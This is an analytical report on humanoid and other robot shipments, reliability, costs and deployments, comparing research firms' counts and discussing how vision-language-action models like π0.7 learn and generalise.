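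The figures for Agility come from Denain and Rivière. To allow for some exaggeration, they assume the plant could make about 6,000 robots a year. It would still be running at less than a tenth of that capacity.

UBTech's gap exists because its new plant contributed nothing to first-half sales. The plant started production only in August, according to *优必选，追上了宇树？* (王, 2026). UBTech originally planned to ship 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots in 2026 and later raised the target to 5,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Reaching the new target would take about 4,000 deliveries in the second half, more than four times as many as in the first.

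AgiBot's target comes from the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot also sells quadrupeds, and the target may include them. If it covers humanoids alone, AgiBot would have to ship at least 30,000 in the second half of 2026, while Counterpoint counted only about 16,000 from all makers in the third quarter.

In March 2025, the US company Figure announced a production line that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Omdia estimates that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer that year. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that by 2028 it would have a US factory able to make 30,000 robots a year, so its planned capacity can't be compared with output yet.

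Analysts' forecasts have tended to be too low and makers' targets too high, so neither is a good substitute for a count. In June 2026, Morgan Stanley was forecasting sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China for the year. By the end of September, Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 worldwide, nearly all of them from Chinese makers. In April, the research firm IDC forecast in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that annual shipments would exceed 510,000 by 2030. By October its forecast was more than 750,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

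### The humanoid series

Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. IDC counted about 18,000 shipped (CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed, and Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 were produced.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. The lowest, reported by GDN Online (2026), is from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm. Two Chinese industry bodies published the highest, although they counted only robots from China. One is the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The other is the Committee of 100, whose report Tao and Zhang (2026) describe in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

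| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Multiple of a year earlier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 3.7 | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | almost 4 | about 6 months |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 5.3 | 5 months |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000, from China only | – | – |

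The doubling times come from the formula given earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so the annual multiplier is 19,100 / 5,100, or about 3.7. Its natural logarithm is 1.32, and 8.32 / 1.32 gives 6.3 months. Denain and Rivière found that output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025.

Smart Analytics Global credits AgiBot with 8,400 robots and Unitree with 5,900, together three-quarters of the world total. It puts the share of all Chinese makers at more than 97%. The next three companies in Counterpoint's ranking are also Chinese: Galbot with just over 1,100 robots, UBTech with about 1,000, and Leju Robotics with 650.

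Third-quarter figures suggest that growth has slowed a little. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped from July to September, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If shipments had kept doubling every six months, the 22,000 in the first half would have been followed by about 18,000 in the third quarter. The actual figures fit a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, especially as both totals are rounded, but IDC's series also shows a slowdown, though a milder one. In that series, shipments multiplied by about 6.1 in 2025 and by 5.3 in the year to the first half of 2026.

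Shipments for 2026 will probably total between 50,000 and 60,000. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000, which would require the industry to ship only 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. 中财网's *宇树科技人形机器人收入过半 产业化奇点已至* (2026) cites a broker's forecast of 81,700, which would require more shipments in the fourth quarter than in the first three combined.

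### Why a tiny base makes the trend unreliable

Humanoids went from a few thousand a year to a few tens of thousands, with a doubling time of six months. Almost any new product can grow at that rate for a while, so this growth is not the strong support for the fast view that it would be in a mature industry.

Denain and Rivière note that robotic lawn mowers are growing by more than 300% a year, so they at least quadruple annually, as humanoids do. Wheeled robots as a whole, the category that includes mowers, take three and a half years to double. The mower figure would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how fast the world could expand its production of wheeled robots.

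Small counting errors can also change the estimated growth rate considerably. If Smart Analytics Global had missed 1,000 robots in the first half of 2025, the true multiplier would be 3.1 and the doubling time more than seven months. Missing 1,000 industrial robots in an annual count would hardly change their growth rate. A single large order can also affect the estimate. AgiBot has more than 300 robots at one theme park in southern China, according to Gasgoo. An order of that size would have been 6% of world shipments in the first half of 2025.

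There is hardly any data from before 2025. Charles Moon of Counterpoint told Daily Maverick that the firm had no comparable figure for 2024 because that year was mostly prototypes and pilot production. The broker's series gives a 2024 total of 2,600. Growth rates measured from 2024 therefore mainly reflect companies starting to sell robots.

Growth so far has also required little of what the two camps disagree about. One large factory could make all the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, and that manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated lines or better supply chains. They see this as a reason to doubt the trend, but also as a reason it could last, since manufacturers can still make those investments if demand grows.

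### Why the counts disagree

The three research firms differ mostly over the smaller makers. Their figures for AgiBot are 8,400, 8,600 and 9,700, a spread of about 15%. For all other companies together, Smart Analytics Global puts the total at 10,700 robots, Counterpoint at about 12,300 and IDC at about 16,400. Dozens of start-ups sell a few hundred machines each and are hard to track, so a firm that searches more thoroughly will count more robots.

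They may also define "humanoid" differently. 何 (2026) reports in *宇树人形机器人下线1.8万台，但上半年被智元反超* that Unitree's total of 18,000 excludes models on wheeled bases. Counterpoint's account of AgiBot's humanoids includes the wheeled G series.

The higher Chinese totals are harder to explain. The industry bodies may have counted output instead of sales, but that probably would not account for the whole gap. Unitree built about 18% more humanoids than it delivered in 2025, and adding 18% to Counterpoint's 22,000 gives only 26,000. Both bodies also have an interest in making the industry look large. The research firms' lower figures are the safer choice, partly because at least one of Counterpoint's figures can be checked against company accounts. Its 4.4% share for UBTech implies about 970 robots, and UBTech reported selling 921 full-size humanoids.

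Reports based on the same firm's data can seem to contradict each other. Gasgoo reports that China accounted for 77.9% of IDC's total for the first half of 2026, while Koetsier (2026) gives 95% from the same data in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. They could both be right if 77.9% is the share of robots sold in China and 95% is the share made by Chinese companies.

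Combining counts from different sources can produce misleading growth rates. Omdia's count of 13,000 for 2025 and an annual rate of 80,000 based on the Committee of 100's figure would give a doubling time of 4.6 months. IDC's 18,000 for 2025 and Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 for 2026 would give 6.9 months. A growth rate is meaningful only if the same organisation counted the same kind of robot in both years. The disagreement about levels matters less, because the highest count for the first half of 2026 is about twice the lowest, a difference of roughly six months of growth at the recent pace.

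### Industrial robots

Industrial robots have a much longer and steadier record. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, annual installations would double in about six and a half years.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
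|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Almost all of the growth took place in China, where factories installed nearly 60,000 more robots than in 2024, compared with a worldwide increase of about 60,000. Installations rose by about 6,700 in the United States, India and Brazil combined, but this offset only a little over half of the declines in Japan, Germany and Italy. The world growth rate of 11% therefore combines much faster growth in China with almost no growth in the rest of the world.

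Installations also differ from a country's output. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, or 55%, down from 57% a year earlier. Foreign suppliers' sales there rose by about a quarter, and Chinese suppliers' by 15%.

The operational stock grew 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than twice the number seven years earlier. The IFR estimates the stock by assuming that each robot works for twelve years and then leaves service, not by surveying factories about which machines still run. The stock rose by roughly 410,000 while factories installed more than 600,000 robots, so about 190,000 older ones dropped out of the estimate. If factories started keeping robots longer or scrapping them sooner, this series would not show it.

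The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026, a rise of 9%, and 806,000 in 2029. Between those years, installations would grow by about 7% a year, a rate at which they would double in ten years. The IFR forecasts slower growth than in 2025 even though it expects better AI and machine vision to open up new uses for robots.

No comparable stock estimate exists for humanoids. Adding the broker's figure for 2024 to Counterpoint's for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 gives about 57,000 robots, slightly more than 1% of the industrial stock. The number of those robots still in use is lower, because some have broken down or gone into storage.

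### Five kinds of robot compared

Denain and Rivière estimate growth rates for all five kinds of robot whose output appeared earlier. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The annual multipliers come from the doubling-time formula, and the final column shows how many more robots makers would produce in the next year if the trend continued.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Annual multiplier | Extra output in the next year |
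|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 | 48,000 |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 | 105,000 |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 | 50,000 |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 | 4.6 million |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 | 7.2 million |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but makers of robotic arms would add about as many machines in a year as humanoid makers would. The figure for arms is lower than the IFR's because it is an estimate of output rather than a count of installations, and it predates the IFR's 2025 results.

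Quadrupeds are the best available guide to how fast makers can expand production of a new kind of legged robot. Their output is five times that of humanoids, and Denain and Rivière consider the trend more reliable because customers buy the machines for practical work. Unitree's sales support the trend. The company sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022 and 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. If sales continued at the same rate for the rest of 2025, they doubled about every eleven months from 2022 to 2025. Prices also fell sharply. Chinese makers now charge over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

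Figures for drones and wheeled robots show that the world can already make tens of millions of simple robots a year, but they are little help in judging how fast companies could make machines with dozens of precise joints.

### Price, size and working life

Unit counts give equal weight to a half-size robot that dances at a theme park and a full-size one that carries boxes. In the first half of 2026, UBTech's revenue from its 921 full-size humanoids was 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan each (roughly $95,000). That is nearly four times Unitree's average price in 2025, which was 167,600 yuan. Full-size models accounted for 41.6% of the industry's revenue of about $440 million in 2025, according to IDC, but only about a quarter of AgiBot's units (1,300 of about 5,200).

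A changing mix of sizes can also make costs seem to fall when they haven't. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. Part of that drop may be the kind of cost reduction that Davidson and Hadshar's argument for accelerating growth relies on. But Unitree sells a medium-sized G1 and a compact R1 alongside its full-size H1, and selling a larger share of the smaller models would lower the average even if no model became cheaper to make. A price series for one model, with the same motors and payload throughout, would be much better evidence.

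The same problem affects industrial robots. An arm that lifts car bodies and one that handles phone parts each count as one robot, so a shift from car plants to electronics could raise the number of installations while total lifting capacity fell.

Working life matters even more for growth. If makers produce 100,000 robots a year, the stock eventually reaches a million if each robot lasts ten years, but only 100,000 if each lasts one year, because after the first year every new robot replaces an old one. Musk is concerned that an Optimus might wear out after a month. At that lifespan, a Fremont line running at its full capacity of a million robots a year would sustain a workforce of only about 83,000.

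## Useful work and reliability

Robot sales figures include machines used for entertainment and machines that are never unpacked. A robot adds to physical capacity only if it does work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, with little human help, for long enough to repay its cost. The research firm Interact Analysis counted just over 20,000 humanoids made in 2025 and estimates that about 10% of them, or about 2,000, went into real-world use, up from dozens in 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). Most of those 2,000 were in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investments or ties between suppliers.

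### What buyers wanted humanoids for

Two research firms seem to contradict each other about what humanoid robots were used for in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at more than 60% of humanoid shipments. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to GDN Online.

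The difference between the two firms' totals cannot explain the gap. Counterpoint counted about 2,900 more robots than Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100. Even if all the extra robots were for entertainment or research, about 10,300 such robots would remain in Smart Analytics Global's count, or 54% of its total. But Smart Analytics Global's breakdown leaves less than 30% for all uses outside industry and commerce.

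The two firms must therefore be using different categories. Counterpoint sorts robots by what they do, and attributes about 19% of shipments to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or 37% in total. About a third of all shipments would have to move out of Counterpoint's entertainment and research group for the two firms to agree. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) does not define "commercial", but Smart Analytics Global probably counts many performing robots as commercial, because companies rent them out. Counterpoint says AgiBot's small X2 is popular in China's rental market for performances.

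Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it shows factories and warehouses separately. Together they took 18% of shipments, or about 4,000 robots. IDC's figures also show useful work growing from a low base. Research and education, performance, and government data-collection centres took 83.8% of shipments in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Shipments for all other uses therefore rose from about 2,900 in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in six months. Some of these robots went to shops and tourist sites, and a few were small robots that families bought for companionship or to teach children.

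Even the manufacturing share measures purchases rather than useful work. A robot that a car plant buys for a trial counts as manufacturing, whether or not an engineer stands beside it all day. Jiang Han, an analyst at the consultancy Pangoal, told the World Internet Conference (2026) that many of the large deliveries companies announce still go to universities and research institutions. At Unitree, research and education customers provided 73.6% of revenue in 2025 and industrial uses provided 9%, according to CNMRA's account of the company's prospectus.

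### State demand and a crowded industry

Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of world demand in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global, and the Chinese state creates part of that demand. Government data-collection centres, which use robots to record training data, are still major buyers. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a national programme required local governments and state-owned companies to test and deploy the technology within the year, in fields from manufacturing to disaster relief. When a state-owned factory buys a robot to comply, the sale is weak evidence that the robot is worth its price.

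China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has twice warned about overcrowding among humanoid robot makers. In November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 of them, over half of which were start-ups or companies from other industries. According to China Daily, Li warned of "a surge of highly similar products" that would leave less room for research. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025) called this a rare official expression of concern. Goldman Sachs had also warned that makers were expanding production without orders, according to eNCA's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk*.

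The second warning came in August 2026, when Li urged companies to avoid blind expansion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports that at the same briefing Li said the commission would build a system for collecting data from real robots and encourage companies to open their workplaces to robots. The commission is therefore adding to demand while warning about supply. Shipments could fall because the state bought fewer robots, even if the robots were improving, or rise even if the robots were still clumsy.

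### Measures of reliability

Five measures would say more than sales about whether robots can replace workers:

- The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes a task correctly.
- Interventions per hour are the times a person has to step in, on the spot or by remote control.
- Relative speed compares the robot's output per hour with a trained worker's on the same task.
- Mean time between failures is the average number of operating hours between breakdowns.
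- Service life is the number of hours a robot works before its owner replaces it.

A robot with a high success rate on single steps can still have a low success rate on whole jobs. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 100-step job without a mistake in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of attempts, or 37%. The table extends this to a robot that takes five seconds per step, or 720 steps an hour. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that each one takes a person five minutes to fix.

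| Success rate per step | Jobs of 100 steps with no mistake | Interventions per hour | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 7.2 | 1 or 2 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.72 | about 17 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.07 | about 170 |

The first robot would look impressive in a video, but it would save less than half of a worker's time. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets one person look after ten times as many robots.

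A robot that detects its own mistakes can become more reliable without becoming more skilful. If it fails on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten failures by trying again, only one step in 1,000 needs a person. A demonstration of a robot picking up something it has dropped can therefore be better evidence of reliability than a flawless run. Lee warns that progress from one nine to the next, such as from 99% to 99.9%, is hard to predict. In a debate with Cotra, Lee recalls that the software of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

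### What an hour of robot work costs

Reliability also determines whether a cheap robot provides cheap labour. Leaving out electricity and interest, the cost of doing what a worker does in an hour is

(*P*/*L* + *R*/*M* + *fw*) / *s*

where *P* is the robot's price, *L* its service life in hours, *R* the cost of a repair and *M* the mean time between failures. A person earning *w* an hour spends a fraction *f* of the time supervising it, and *s* is its speed relative to a worker.

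Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works 6,000 hours a year, each repair costs $500, and the robot's supervisor earns $30 an hour. The robot's price is close to the average implied by IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 (just over $740 million for nearly 25,000 robots). In the best case, the robot lasts five years, breaks down once every 1,000 hours, works as fast as a person and shares its supervisor with 49 other robots.

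| Case | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|
| Best case | $2.10 |
| Half speed | $4.20 |
| Breaks down every week | about $6 |
| One supervisor for two robots | $16.50 |
| Wears out after a month | about $61 |
| Lasts one year, breaks down every week, half speed, one supervisor for four robots | about $34 |

The middle rows each change one thing from the best case. No single fault in the last row would make the robot more expensive than a $30-an-hour worker, but together they do. A short service life does so on its own. Binder's six-week payback time in AI Frontiers equals 1,000 hours of non-stop work, but a robot that wore out after a month would work only about 720 hours and never repay its price.

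Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Weekly breakdowns add about $4 to the robot's hourly cost if a technician can swap the motor on site for $500, but $26 if the arm has to be shipped and rebuilt for $3,000.

Repairs also take human labour. If a million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took a person four hours, the fleet would need 100,000 full-time technicians. With a breakdown every 1,000 hours, it would need fewer than 12,000. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers could fill either number of jobs, so frequent breakdowns would not stop the first million robots. Breakdowns would matter far more in a robot economy that had to run without people. Lee argues that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could keep replacing robots that broke down every week, but one that needed tens of millions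 could not.

### Robots at work in factories and warehouses

The US company Figure has published some of the most detailed results from a factory, BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and had to place three parts within each 84-second cycle. Figure reported in November 2025 that over eleven months the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

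Those figures describe a small amount of real production work. The total running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for a single robot. Loading 30,000 sets of parts at 84 seconds each would take 700 of those 1,250 hours, so the robots may have spent much of the remaining time waiting, or may have taken longer per set.

Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placements and no human interventions during a shift. A robot working at full pace makes nearly 1,300 placements in a ten-hour shift, so at exactly 99% it would get about 13 wrong. It would need a success rate of about 99.95% to get through half of its shifts without a mistake, unless it could correct its own errors.

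Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has the simpler job of carrying plastic totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. That averages about 270 per working day since commercial work began in June 2024. A person moving one tote a minute would move 270 in four and a half hours. The milestone is better evidence of a customer's continued use of the robot for over a year than of the robot's speed.

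IDC found that Figure, Agility and their US rival Apptronik were still largely in pilot testing in 2025, with shipments in the tens, according to IT Brief Australia.

UBTech has far more robots in the field, and its customers are mainly car and electronics manufacturers. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 reached 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity, and only on certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At UBTech's average price of about $95,000, a full-size robot working 6,000 hours a year at 40% of a worker's speed would cost about $8 per hour of equivalent human work if it lasted five years, and about $40 if it lasted one. These figures exclude repairs and supervision. Chinese factory workers earn much less than $30 an hour, so a robot has to cost less to compete with them than in the US example.

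The newer deployments in China cover more kinds of work:

| Maker | Work reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AgiBot | Groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer (consumer electronics) and Joyson Electronics (car parts) |
| Galbot | Pharmacy robots in nearly 100 shops in more than ten cities; a successful test on production lines at the battery maker CATL |
| Galaxea | Warehouse sorting and shelving in partnership with the retailer JD.com |

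The two factory entries come from Counterpoint. The pharmacy and warehouse entries come from Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), which got the pharmacy figure from Galbot itself. A hundred shops is a substantial deployment for a new machine, since engineers would find it harder to hide faults across ten cities than in one showroom. But Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies as an important source of training data, so a robot can be worth installing for its data before its work covers its cost.

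Wang expects most robots to stay semi-autonomous in the near term, with fixed rules or human operators handling some tasks. Robots that rely fully on AI would start in jobs where customers can tolerate slow work and mistakes. Interact Analysis does not expect large-scale commercial use across several industries until after 2032. That forecast assumes ordinary progress in AI, so it is poor evidence about what robots could do if AI controlled them much better, as the fast view assumes.

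### Tesla's hands, gears and software

Tesla's problems are informative because it has money, mass-production experience and a large factory, yet still cannot make a robot it is ready to sell. In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported trouble with the robot's hands and the automated equipment on the production line. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) reported that parts arrived at assembly out of alignment and that suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

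Musk told investors in October that a robot's fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that they cannot heal as human skin does, as Lambert reports. Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that workers could swap quickly, instead of building touch sensors into the hand, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. The glove would still wear out, but replacing it every few weeks and keeping the motors underneath could make wear much cheaper to manage.

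One of Tesla's engineers told investors that the custom gears in its humanoid robot still raised concerns about reliability. A worn gear inside a joint is harder to replace than a fingertip, and a humanoid has dozens of joints. If each of 40 joints failed on average once in 10,000 hours, the robot would have a joint failure about every 250 hours. To average 1,000 hours between failures across the whole robot, each joint would have to average 40,000 hours.

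Software is also holding Optimus back. The robots in Tesla's factories work in supervised areas on specific tasks that engineers have programmed, and learning a basic task can take them days. Musk has acknowledged problems with the design of the AI. Tesla plans to sell a different version from the one it is now producing, and that version has to meet stricter durability standards.

### Brains or bodies

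Better AI could make millions of existing robots useful very quickly if the main limit is control, but if the limit is their bodies, someone has to design, test and build better ones first. Cotra leans towards control, and Binder writes more firmly in AI Frontiers that "hardware is not the bottleneck". Binder argues that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion at great cost. AI systems can now fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Machines also don't need human hands to use human tools, because a manufacturer can mount the tool directly on the arm.

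Lee thinks control, hands, energy use and repair all limit robots. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days.

Lee and Cotra disagree less about robot hands than it first appears. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment around them, with bigger knobs for example. Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which mass production might solve. If not, researchers still lack some basic knowledge, and neither money nor larger factories would be enough. Their disagreement over durability is harder to resolve. An industrial arm can be reliable because it is bolted to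 the floor, takes power from a cable and can be as heavy as it needs to be, whereas a humanoid has to carry its motors and batteries.

Athletic feats add little evidence that robots can do useful work reliably. In August 2026 the Chinese humanoid Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, according to Xinhua, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Lee had already argued that dancing and other large movements are relatively easy for robots. The race shows that a robot's motors and legs can be powerful, but it lasted less than ten seconds and didn't require the robot to use its hands.

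Evidence from the industry points to problems with both control and durability. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports Chinese executives saying that humanoids struggle when a task calls for intuition or departs from a programmed routine, which suggests a control problem. Wang lists immature AI, a shortage of data and hardware that does not last. Tesla has problems of both kinds. On this evidence, control limits the range of jobs that robots can do, and durability would limit how cheaply they could do them even if control were perfect.

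Much better AI would probably help with durability too, by designing better gears and finding the causes of failures faster. But engineers would still need to test the results, and running one joint non-stop for 10,000 hours takes almost fourteen months. They could shorten this by testing many joints at once under heavier loads, although they would then have to assume that joints wear out the same way in normal use.

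#### Teleoperated robots

Teleoperation is the most direct test because a person controls the same robot body from a distance in place of the AI. Suppose a worker packs 100 boxes an hour, a skilled operator using a humanoid packs 40, and the same humanoid under AI control packs 25. If the AI imitated the operator perfectly, the robot's output would rise by 60% but would still be far below the worker's. The remaining gap would come from the body or from the controls, since an operator who sees through a camera and has no sense of touch has a disadvantage that an AI might not share.

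Wang expects teleoperated humanoids to find their first real commercial use in dangerous jobs, and where an operator in a low-wage region can replace a worker in a high-wage one. If customers pay for this, it will show that current robot bodies are good enough for some jobs, as Cotra and Binder believe, but not for most. Customers in both cases have a special reason to accept slow work, as did the users of Binder's remote manipulators. Teleoperation also doesn't help if the robot breaks down every week, so the most useful evidence would come from months of paid work, with records of the operator's speed and every repair.

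#### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Starship's delivery robots avoid most of the difficulties that humanoids face because each is a box on wheels that has no hands and travels at about four miles an hour. Starship announced its millionth delivery in January 2021 and its nine-millionth in October 2025, so its cumulative deliveries doubled about every eighteen months. That is rapid growth for a delivery company, but even with a working product, Starship's deliveries grew far more slowly than humanoid shipments, which have recently doubled in six months.

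Lee blames some mixture of maintenance, the engineering needed to make the robots easy to repair, and thin profit margins, but is unsure of the exact cause. A robot that delivers a student's lunch earns a few dollars per trip, so modest repair costs can eliminate the profit. During an industrial explosion, a robot that could build factories would be worth much more, and its owners would tolerate more repairs. Starship is therefore good evidence that working robots do not spread automatically, but weak evidence about how fast they would spread if demand were intense.

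Waymo's history supports Cotra on the order of events. People could already drive its cars well, so the vehicles, apart from their added sensors, were ready long before the software. Once the software was good enough, paid rides grew quickly, from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling in less than five months on average. Growth then slowed. Weekly rides had passed 400,000 by February 2026, which implies a doubling time of more than a year over those ten months.

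That slowdown fits Lee's expectation that Waymo would need years to build vehicles and win approval city by city. Superintelligent management might shorten the time needed to build vehicles, and the special economic zones in *AI 2027* would remove much of the approval delay. But humanoid makers have to develop control systems, durable bodies and a repair trade at the same time, whereas Waymo could start from cars that carmakers had spent a century making durable and that mechanics already knew how to repair.

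## Robot learning: whether skill carries over to new tasks and places

Robots that build factories would have to learn thousands of jobs, while Waymo's software had to learn one. The speed of an industrial explosion therefore depends partly on how much new training each job requires. If a robot that folds boxes needs months of recordings before it can wire a motor, better AI will spread through physical work one job at a time. If it needs an hour of recordings, a factory could retrain its robots about as quickly as it could rearrange its equipment.

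Many of the leading groups use vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces their rise to July 2023, when Google trained a language model that could also process images, so that it generated robot actions directly.

### How a vision-language-action model works

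The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. Its training starts with demonstrations, in which a person operates a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and motor commands. Annotators then label each stretch of the recording with what the robot is doing, such as "open the fridge door". The company adds video of people doing chores, public robot datasets, and recordings of robots run by its earlier models, including failed attempts.

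Before training on any of this, the network could already recognise objects such as a fridge. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, started from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had learned from images and text. They attached a smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which produces the movements.

Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did next. It maximises the average, over all the recordings, of

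log π(*a* | *o*, *c*)

where *a* is the next short sequence of movements, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, *c* is the context, and π is the probability that the model gives to *a*. The context includes the instruction and a description of how well the demonstration went: its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. These labels let the model learn from poor demonstrations without imitating them, because a user can later ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. Without the labels, adding lower-quality laundry recordings could make the model worse. With them, it kept improving.

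Reinforcement learning can then improve the model through practice. The robot attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to make its π\*0.6 models faster and more reliable at particular tasks. A later model, π0.7, learned from recordings of robots running those models. It roughly matched them at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, without separate training for each task.

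π0.7 controls a robot by predicting 50 movements at a time, about one second's worth on most of the company's machines. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model predicts again from new images, so it can respond within about half a second if a cup slips. Two slower programs can guide it, one by choosing the next subtask and the other by generating a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

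### Four degrees of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to succeed in conditions absent from the training data. Robots need different degrees of it in factories and in homes.

| What is new | When a factory robot faces it | When a home robot faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whenever parts vary | Every day |
| Room | Rarely, since most robots stay at one station | On the first day |
| Task | When the product changes, usually with notice | Often, with no engineer present |
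| Robot body | When the factory buys a new model | When the owner buys a new model |

A factory robot can generalise less than a home robot because engineers can record demonstrations at each station. Suppose converting a group of car plants creates 10,000 different manual tasks. Recording one hour of demonstrations per task would take 10,000 hours, or about five person-years. Recording 100 hours per task would take 500 person-years, which a very rich company could still manage by hiring 2,000 people for three months.

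Factories are the easier part of an industrial explosion for robots whose skills don't carry over well to new tasks and places. Mining, construction and repair are more like housework, because every site is different and problems arise without warning. A robot that needs an hour of demonstrations before each unfamiliar repair would still need a person who could do the repair.

### New rooms and new robot bodies

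Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model, π0.5, in three real homes that were not in its training data (*π0.5*, 2025). In each home, robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks, including putting items in drawers, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink. A year later, Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 a harder test, with 14 scenarios in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. Each scenario had three to six instructions, and π0.7 followed far more of them correctly than π0.5 did.

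The researchers also tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data, in which robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models struggled and π0.7 did much better. In a factory, a robot that ignores a changed instruction could keep building the previous product.

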